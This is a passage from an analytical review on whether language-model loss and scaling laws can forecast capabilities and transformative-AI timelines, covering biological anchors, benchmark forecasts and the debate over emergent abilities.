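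Forecasters in one tournament thought transformative AI much less likely than Epoch's model implies when it uses their own numbers. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' inputs imply a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their direct estimate was 3.75%. The experts' inputs imply 65%, and their direct estimate was 16%. The forecasters may have doubted that low enough loss brings the needed abilities, or they may not have seen what their inputs implied.

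### Biological anchors and the horizon length

An older method makes the missing assumption into a variable. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the human brain and estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. For the part of the report that she weights most heavily, the formula is:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

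F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second (about three or four words of text). Cotra's central estimate for F is 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, with a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14, and K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size.

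H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In next-token prediction this can be as short as one token, because every token gives feedback. If the task is running a company, it might take years to find out whether a change in strategy helped. Cotra treats each data point as lasting for H, so a horizon ten times longer makes training ten times as expensive. A summary by Epoch AI gives the resulting estimates:

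| Horizon | Effective horizon length | Central estimate of training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |

The remaining weight goes to other biological comparisons, such as the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, and to the possibility that every comparison gives too low an estimate.

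Cotra called the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and found everything from one second to several years plausible. She thought models trained on short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work. In customer service, for instance, the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. But she thought transformative AI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and that training might need similarly long feedback. Inferring transformative ability from next-token loss assumes that short-horizon training is enough. This assumption makes Cotra's central estimate 100,000 times lower than it would be with the long horizon.

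That factor of 100,000 moves the date by only five to nine years, assuming that growth in effective computation doesn't slow down before then. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computation. Cotra's inputs implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold a year, which gives nine years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses 10.7-fold growth, based on Epoch's more recent data. At that rate, the factor takes five years.

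Cotra's original forecast had a median of about 2050, which she had revised to 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate was closer to 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of how much less compute new image classifiers needed to match a model from 2012, and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, gave a median of 2043. With Epoch's newer numbers, it gives 2030.

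These revisions correct how fast computation becomes available but leave the value of H unresolved. Astral Codex Ten rules out the shortest horizon because existing systems already manage tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. But the length of task a finished model can complete is different from the length of feedback it needed in training, and a model trained on short feedback might still learn to do long tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* questions whether H should multiply the data requirement at all, even if that requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If it shouldn't, long tasks do not need the enormous training runs in the lower rows of the table. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defends the estimate as a way to set rough bounds, which is a more reasonable use for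 one that spans so many orders of magnitude.

### What the limit leaves open

The compression argument describes a model whose loss has almost finished falling, and doesn't give the order in which abilities arrive before then. Training favours the patterns that lower loss most for the capacity they use. How much a pattern lowers loss depends heavily on how often it occurs, and useful abilities can rely on rare patterns. Branwen acknowledged in 2020 that, as far as he knew, nobody had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do, and nobody could say what a further 30% fall in loss would bring.

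Suppose an ability lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in 100,000, such as the key step of a proof. The average loss then falls by 5/100,000 = 0.00005 nats. At Chinchilla's scale, a developer would get the same reduction from about 0.2% more computation. Nobody could tell from the loss curve when a model gained the ability, and two models with equal loss could easily differ in whether they have it.

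The example also limits what the Direct Approach can establish. At 5,600 tokens per paper, about 19 papers in 20 would contain no such token, so a model without the ability could usually pass for a scientist for the length of a paper. A defender can reply that decisive steps are much more common in scientific papers than on the internet as a whole, and that forecasters should use the loss on scientific text. This is a good reply, but it replaces the single loss curve with a separate curve for each kind of work, whereas Epoch's own forecast uses a law fitted to internet text. A commenter on Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* raises the related possibility that new training data unrelated to science could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability.

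Small changes in loss are equally poor evidence that nothing important is happening. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that loss would keep falling but predicted that the models after GPT-3 would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It expected them to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but led to little. The gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that this was wrong. They support Branwen's expectation that bigger models would reason, but they don't show that lower loss was sufficient, because the systems owed much to reinforcement learning as well as to pretraining.

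### No human level on the loss curve

Human prediction loss, if it were known, might serve as a reference point on the loss curve. Branwen puts it at about 0.7 bits per character and suggests that a model with a lower loss, able to predict any text as well as a person could, would have to count as truly understanding it. In a footnote, he guesses that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's and estimates, in an extrapolation he calls irresponsible, that reaching human level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation.

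In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had sixty people read random web pages one token at a time and guess the next token. Participants were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

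The first experiment measured accuracy rather than loss, so a second estimated people's perplexity. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed them two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They estimated from 1,640 comparisons that people were worse at prediction than GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The size of the gap is uncertain because participants could choose among only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often badly calibrated. In the first experiment, the gap also shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. But the models were fairly clearly better than people, and larger models have since improved much further.

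Liu finds that a token averages about 4.5 characters, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 nats per token is about 0.63 bits per character. This is below Branwen's figure for people, though the comparison is rough because the texts and tokens differ. Yet Chinchilla could not do most of the work that people do by writing.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing well and predicting well are different tasks. A writer needs one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing many names, facts and formats. A model can therefore make up for weak reasoning with broad knowledge and still get a lower loss than a person. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that prediction is harder than writing, but it means that achieving a lower loss than people does not show that a model has their other abilities. The Direct Approach avoids this problem by comparing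 the model with a perfect predictor of human text instead of a human predictor, but its target is then the irreducible loss, whose value is uncertain.

### Recorded plans and new situations

Disempowering humanity would require a system to choose actions in situations that no text describes, against people who respond to those actions. Predicting a written plan is easier because during pretraining the model is always given the true text up to the current token, a setup called teacher forcing. After the first nine steps of a published proof, the tenth may be obvious, and the difficult choice of approach may have affected only a few tokens near the start. When the model writes a proof itself, it has to make that choice and then continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

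*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that a model could predict tokens better than people do and still plan poorly. The paper attributes the planning failure it studies to the training method, not to the Transformer, the network design that language models use. It also cites work in which models learn multi-step tasks once the training text spells out each intermediate step. The failure may therefore depend on whether the text records how its author reached the answer.

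Defenders of the inference reasonably reply to the point about imitation that good predictors must handle text they haven't seen, so they need some general representation of how planners choose, not just memorised plans. Branwen argues that models can learn agency from data that agents produced. A comment on Yudkowsky's post, following a writer known as Janus, distinguishes the trained predictor from what it simulates. Repeatedly sampling from the predictor and feeding the output back creates a simulated process, and if the text describes someone pursuing a goal, that process can pursue it. The process would have real effects if its outputs controlled real tools.

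However, the reply does not guarantee that the strategy will be good. A model that accurately predicts a mediocre strategist's memoir will produce mediocre strategy, even if it could model a better strategist. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an actress who knows a person well enough to play their mistakes without being prone to them herself. To get the best strategy the model can represent, developers need prompting or further training that selects for success, and next-token loss does not measure whether that has worked. Low loss makes it more plausible that a system has the abilities planning requires, but evidence that it can use them has to come from observing what it does.

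Researchers who take scaling laws seriously still disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy. Barnett expects it within 10 to 15 years, while Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla constants, expects it to take at least 30 to 35. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they differ mainly over whether agency is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence.

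## From loss to scores on tests

Testing a model is the most direct way to find out what it can do. If loss predicted test scores, a forecast of loss would also forecast abilities, at least those that somebody has written a test for. Developers want such forecasts because they can't train a very large model several times to see which version does best. They have made some strikingly accurate ones, but mostly for tests they already knew well. The relation between loss and score depends on the training text, the test and how it is scored.

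### The two-step method

Many forecasts use two fitted curves, an approach that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calls traditional. A scaling law predicts the large model's loss from its training computation, and a second curve converts that loss into accuracy. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because accuracy starts near the level of guessing and can't exceed 100%. In a simple form it is:

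accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(s(L − M)))

Here g is the score from guessing, M is the loss at which a model scores halfway between guessing and perfect, and s sets the steepness of the curve. For L, forecasters often use the model's average loss on the correct answers to the test's questions, rather than its loss on general text.

A test with four options per question has g = 0.25. If M = 1.90 and s = 16, then at the curve's steepest point the score rises about 3 percentage points for each 0.01-nat drop in loss, roughly the rate implied by Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on MMLU.

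| Loss (nats per token) | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.20 | 25.6% |
| 2.00 | 37.6% |
| 1.95 | 48.3% |
| 1.90 | 62.5% |
| 1.85 | 76.7% |
| 1.80 | 87.4% |
| 1.60 | 99.4% |

If a developer predicts a loss of 1.90 and the model only reaches 1.93, the loss forecast is off by less than 2%, but the model's accuracy is 54% instead of 62.5%. The two Delphi forecasts had average errors of 0.018 and 0.149 nats. On this curve, missing a loss of 1.90 by those amounts would lower a model's accuracy by 5 and 31 percentage points, respectively.

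Another problem is that a developer can't reliably predict later scores from models on the flat part of the curve. Suppose that every model the developer can afford to train has a loss of 2.20 or more. If M is 1.90, none of them scores above 25.6%, and if M is 1.80, none scores above 25.1%. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone moves the score by more than that difference, so the developer can't tell which curve is right. Yet at a loss of 1.85, the predicted score is 77% if M is 1.90 and 48% if M is 1.80.

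### Forecasts that came true

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The predictions came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Without predicting loss first, OpenAI fitted a power law in computation to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem). It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third easiest group and almost as accurate for the others except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

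These predictions left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI could estimate a pass rate only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solved. The same report describes the Hindsight Neglect task, on which performance had fallen as earlier models got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, and OpenAI acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Meta fitted the first step to models trained with up to 10^22 operations, and training the largest model took almost 4,000 times as many. The predicted score was only slightly too low.

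This is an impressive range, but two things made the forecast easier. Meta fitted the second step partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more computation than the small runs, so it already had scores from higher up the S-curve. GPT-4 had also scored 96% on ARC the year before, and a model of similar ability is on the flat top of the curve, where an error in loss hardly changes the score.

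More recently, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argued that forecasters should predict scores directly from computation, without predicting loss first. Their formula is −ln Q = A/C^α, where C is computation and Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If Q starts at 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computation halves −ln Q, the first increase raises Q to 0.71 and the second raises it to 0.84.

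The Apple team did 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points and the two-step method by 4.4 to 4.7. On ARC Challenge, the two-step curve fitted the smaller runs better than one of the direct formulas did but predicted the larger runs worse. Krajewski and colleagues think the second step magnifies the errors of the first.

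Their results make scores look more predictable than many researchers had thought, but they also make loss less important to the argument. The forecast for each test comes from earlier scores on that test, so it requires an existing test on which some models do better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They found that fits become reliable only beyond a certain amount of computation, which differs from test to test.

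A forecast's usefulness also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of pass rates on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model used for fitting was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation.

### Trends that depend on the set-up

In the best case, a graph of scores against some simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, is close to a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this happens by going back to another team's results on 46 tasks. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. (Researchers dispute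 whether such jumps are real or a product of the scoring.)

Some of the trends also depend on seemingly harmless choices, such as which text is used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher on the test when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code, even though the models and their answers were the same in both cases.

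Different teams can also get different results. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's. The teams had trained their models on some of the same text, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices per question.

The 39% figure is not a success rate for forecasts in general. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend only because its models had such similar losses, and results that covered a wider range showed a clearer trend. Lourie and colleagues also count a task as irregular if scores stay flat and then jump, even though the larger models do learn it. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that anyone can predict a particular score from a particular loss than against the claim that lower loss usually brings better scores. The researchers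 limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better measurement methods may help.

### How wrong answers break the link

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one cause of the trouble by following a multiple-choice question through its scoring. They used five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, they measured how closely the result at each stage of the scoring followed training computation:

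1. The model assigns a log-probability to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, the correlation with computation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.
2. The scorer turns the log-probability into a probability. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, so rank correlations stay the same.
3. The scorer divides by the total probability of all the listed options. Now only about 40% of questions have a correlation above 0.75.
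4. The scorer marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. The correlations fall further.

The link between loss and test scores weakens mostly when the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them.

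A model's answer can even get worse while its loss improves. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives the correct option 0.06 and one of the wrong options 0.10. The loss on the correct option has fallen from 3.9 to 2.8 nats, but the larger model picks the wrong option.

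These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift matters only when it moves a wrong option above or below the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother measure, did not solve the problem, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately might solve it, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

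The study covered only multiple-choice tests and models with up to 13 billion parameters. Open-ended work has no list of options, so the alternatives to a good action include everything else the model might do. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring pass rates directly, as OpenAI did, but only if the models sometimes pass.

### What a given loss is worth

Two models with the same loss may have learned different things, mainly because they were trained on different text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 saved versions of models by plotting their loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text shifted the resulting curve a great deal. Changing the model's size or the training settings made almost no difference, and replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different network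 design, changed the curve only slightly.

Two of their models had the same design, 417 million parameters each, and the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of general text. One was trained on educational web pages and the other on C4, a broad sample of the web. On the correct answers to MMLU's exam questions, the model trained on educational pages had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33, a gap that corresponds to a factor of about 22 in probability. On questions about everyday physical situations, the C4 model did slightly better, with a loss of 3.76 against 3.96.

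Krajewski and colleagues saw a similar effect in test scores. Models they trained only on C4 still improved at general questions but did no better than chance at mathematics and programming.

When the training text is fixed, the relation between loss and test scores can be very tight. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with 14 million to 600 million parameters fall on a single curve of score against loss for each task, whether the developers repeated the text or paraphrased it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this pattern perplexity-capability correspondence. The pattern is good evidence for the second link of the inference, and a developer who keeps the same data can reasonably use loss to summarise a base model's progress.

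However, developers of the largest models change their training data from one generation to the next. Meta attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data, together with larger scale. After small trials of different mixtures, it raised the share of mathematics, reasoning and code to about 42% of the tokens. A curve that links Llama 2's loss to its scores may not hold for a model trained on a different mixture, although it worked well enough in the ARC forecast.

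Even models trained on identical text can score differently on tests once their loss is close to the lowest possible value. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificially generated text, for which they could calculate that value. The models filled in missing words rather than predicting the next one. To test each model, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal state.

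| Model | Loss | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% |
| Training with an added objective meant to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% |

The lookup table had the worst result despite having the lowest possible loss. Larger models also scored up to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with the same loss. This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that size hardly matters, but the differences were clearest near the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues thought it would take too much compute to get that close on real text.

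The experiment is relevant to the compression argument, which is about models close to the lowest possible loss. The lookup table predicts missing words perfectly, yet the structure behind the sentences is harder to extract from it than from an ordinary network. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to settle on solutions that transfer well to other tasks. This supports the expectation that abilities follow from low loss, but it also means that those abilities depend partly on how training reached that loss.

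### Better signals than average loss

To address these problems, researchers have looked for measures that keep more information than an average over tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network predicts a model's scores on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-curve fitted to the loss. On some tasks, scores levelled off or fell as models grew, which an S-curve cannot match.

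In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and by their scores on six harder tests, which covered competition mathematics, programming, advanced science and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the two orders always agree and 0 means they are unrelated.

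They then gave each model worked solutions and recorded its predictions at every token, such as whether the solution's next token was among its top guesses and how uncertain it was. A combination of these measures, fitted on other tests, reached a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.33 for a weighted loss on worked solutions. Measuring loss on scientific text may therefore not be enough to make the Direct Approach work.

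The comparison puts loss at a disadvantage because the 18 models had different training data and post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining computation. But a forecaster predicting what the next generation of AI can do faces the same difficulty. The new measures also did better than loss within single training runs, roughly halving the error of forecasts over an 18-fold range of computation. The new measures require a worked solution to each problem, which Patel and colleagues obtained from other strong models.

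### Which abilities can be forecast

A score is predictable when the test already exists, the small and large models share a training recipe, and the small models already do better than chance. Under these conditions, developers have often predicted scores to within a few points for models trained with several times as much computation, and sometimes for much larger ones. *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies scaling laws to models of particle physics, reports that lower loss went with better results on two held-out benchmarks. It also says that this does not show that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

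The abilities in the disempowerment argument rarely meet the conditions. Hacking is probably the best candidate on Carlsmith's list, since a break-in at a practice target either works or fails, and developers can count the successes of smaller models. A forecast of that count would still only be about practice targets. No test with an agreed score exists for a strategy that would win a lasting advantage over governments. The method of Patel and colleagues needs worked solutions, which nobody can supply because nobody has carried out such a strategy. If today's models fail completely at such a task, their scores are all on the flat part of the curve and fit very different futures equally well.

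The training recipe will probably change too, so a forecast for 2030 or 2040 has to cover models with different data and post-training, and possibly a different design. Patel and colleagues similarly argue that forecasts in present-day research are most valuable where the usual methods' assumptions fail.

This uncertainty is no reason to expect late dates rather than early ones. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 was too low, and GPT-4 did well on a task where the trend had been downwards. If we can't predict from the loss when an ability will arrive, we can't use the loss to rule it out either. Dung relies on the broader record of rising scores, which is evidence for the capability premise, but how strongly it supports that premise depends on how closely the tests resemble the work of gaining power.

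## Sudden abilities and what they do to forecasts

Forecasts of test scores work best when small models already have some success. When every small model fails at a task and a larger one succeeds, researchers call the ability emergent. Both sides of the disempowerment argument cite these cases. Some infer that dangerous abilities could arrive without warning, perhaps soon. Others reply that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests, and that progress is gradual enough to follow.

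### Abrupt, unforeseen and new in kind

Someone who calls an ability emergent may mean that it appeared abruptly, that nobody foresaw it, or that it is new in kind, meaning that the larger model works differently inside and isn't just more accurate. These are often true together, but each can be true without the others.

Suppose a model must get all fifty steps of a task right to succeed. Its score jumps when its accuracy on each step goes from 95% to 99%, though it is only doing the same steps more reliably. Anyone who knew the number of steps and the trend in accuracy could have predicted the jump. An ability can also improve gradually across many models and still surprise everyone, because nobody thought to test for it.

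A new mechanism can form slowly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives an example in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). When a network learns to tell whether certain bits in a string add up to an odd or an even number, its score jumps, but its weights on the relevant bits grow more gradually. A researcher who tracks the weights can therefore see the mechanism forming before the score jumps.

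Whether an ability is foreseeable affects how confidently anyone can predict when it will appear. If it appears abruptly, people have less time to react after the first signs. If it is new in kind, trends from earlier models may not carry over to it.

### The first reports and the mirage reply

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They also adopted the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that quantitative changes can bring qualitative changes in behaviour. Their account therefore included all three claims from the start.

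In their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On the MMLU benchmark, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped only if the model had been trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

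The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then did better than chance without such a change, after training with about five times as much computation as the largest models that had failed.

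Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One gives credit only if the answer matches the reference answer exactly, and the other only if the model puts the most probability on the correct option.

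"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. On two arithmetic tasks, the performance of GPT-3 models jumped with size when only exact answers counted. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved steadily. Testing on more problems showed that even the small models got some answers exactly right, but too few for a short test to detect. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

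Wei and colleagues had seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. Some of their examples were also multiple-choice tests, where compounding errors over a long answer can't explain the sudden rise.

### Fifty steps in a row

A fifty-step problem shows the arithmetic behind the mirage argument. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all fifty right with probability p^50. Its chance of success is 0.5% when p is 0.90, 8% when p is 0.95, and 61% when p is 0.99. With p at 0.90, a test of 100 such problems would show no successes about 60% of the time, so the ability would seem absent.

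Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to near certainty with a few centimetres of added height.

The example shows that a score can jump even when the model improves gradually. To predict the jump, a forecaster needs to know more than the model's accuracy per step, because the steps are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gets every step wrong in 10% of attempts and every step right in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 0.90, but it completes all fifty steps 90% of the time, instead of the 0.5% expected if the steps were independent.

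The mirage argument is therefore much better at explaining why abilities appear abruptly than at helping forecasters predict them. In 2024, Schaeffer and a partly different group of colleagues studied multiple-choice tests to explain why specific abilities had remained so hard to predict.

### Jumps that survive a smooth measure

If scoring were the whole explanation, the jumps should disappear under any continuous measure. Several experiments have found some that don't.

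Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and ran twelve tests on saved versions of them. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in each language, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, after which their scores climbed.

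Du and colleagues checked two continuous measures on the exam questions. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than if the model had given all four options equal probability. They did not check the mathematics problems this way, so the fifty-step explanation could still apply there.

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text Du and colleagues used and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at lower losses. Their curves rise gradually from the threshold, but someone who had seen only the flat part could not have predicted the rise.

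In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers. Between models of the same size, they changed only the random seed, which sets random details such as the network's starting values. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the 40-digit numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

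As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. A developer who trains one model at each size sees only one of the possible results for that size. Suppose 10% of runs succeed at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the largest. The developer then has a 43% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which would look like an ability that needs the largest size.

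Training large models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times, each time training the model further on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some runs scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others matched or beat random guessing. A model three times larger learned the format every time. Across the smaller model's runs, the loss on exam answers fell into separate groups, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster. This is good evidence that average loss can hide such differences, although the ability here was mostly just answering in the right format.

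Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, all those at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability the model gave the correct token stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

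The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Some heads had begun to attend to the previous token and others to copy from the earlier sequence. Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, and recovered most of the ability. In this case, the ability appeared abruptly and depended on a new mechanism.

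*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sensibly argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the measure, the prompt and the choice of test questions, and if a mechanism explains it. Few of the original cases have passed all of these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

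### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for how abilities can jump while the loss falls smoothly. It supposes that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, that a model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.

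Suppose the k-th skill is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and each skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it is useful. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss comes from the skills it still lacks. Their shares add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α, so the reducible loss is a power law in n. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, the reducible loss is also a power law in model size.

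With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills the model has learned removes about 24% of the reducible loss. Learning the thousandth skill removes only about α/n = 0.4/1,000, or 0.04%, of the reducible loss that remains. The total loss looks smooth because its decline is the sum of a very large number of small steps.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way, with 500 subtasks of varying frequency. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. They also measured the loss of language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. The loss dropped all at once on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from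 a different theory, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

If the account is even roughly right, predicting when a skill will arrive requires knowing its place in this order, and the smooth loss curve doesn't show that.

### The choice of axis

Whether progress counts as smooth or sudden also depends on the units. The table describes the same three models in four ways.

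| Accuracy per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Average number of steps to the first error | Success on all fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 | 61% |

The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first in accuracy per step, at 4 points against 5, but eight times as large in the number of steps to the first error. The first improvement raises success on the whole task by about 7 points, and the second raises it by about 53. All the columns are correct, and ability has no natural scale that would favor one of them.

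Combining many tests into one index doesn't remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into points, so on any one test a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. That convention is reasonable, but a different curve would make different rises equal, and progress that appears to accelerate on one scale can be a straight line on another.

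This affects the mirage debate too. Some of the evidence that the jumps disappear with more test data comes from a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% looks as large as a rise from 10% to 100%. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) changes the vertical axis to dispute the claim that the jumps disappear.

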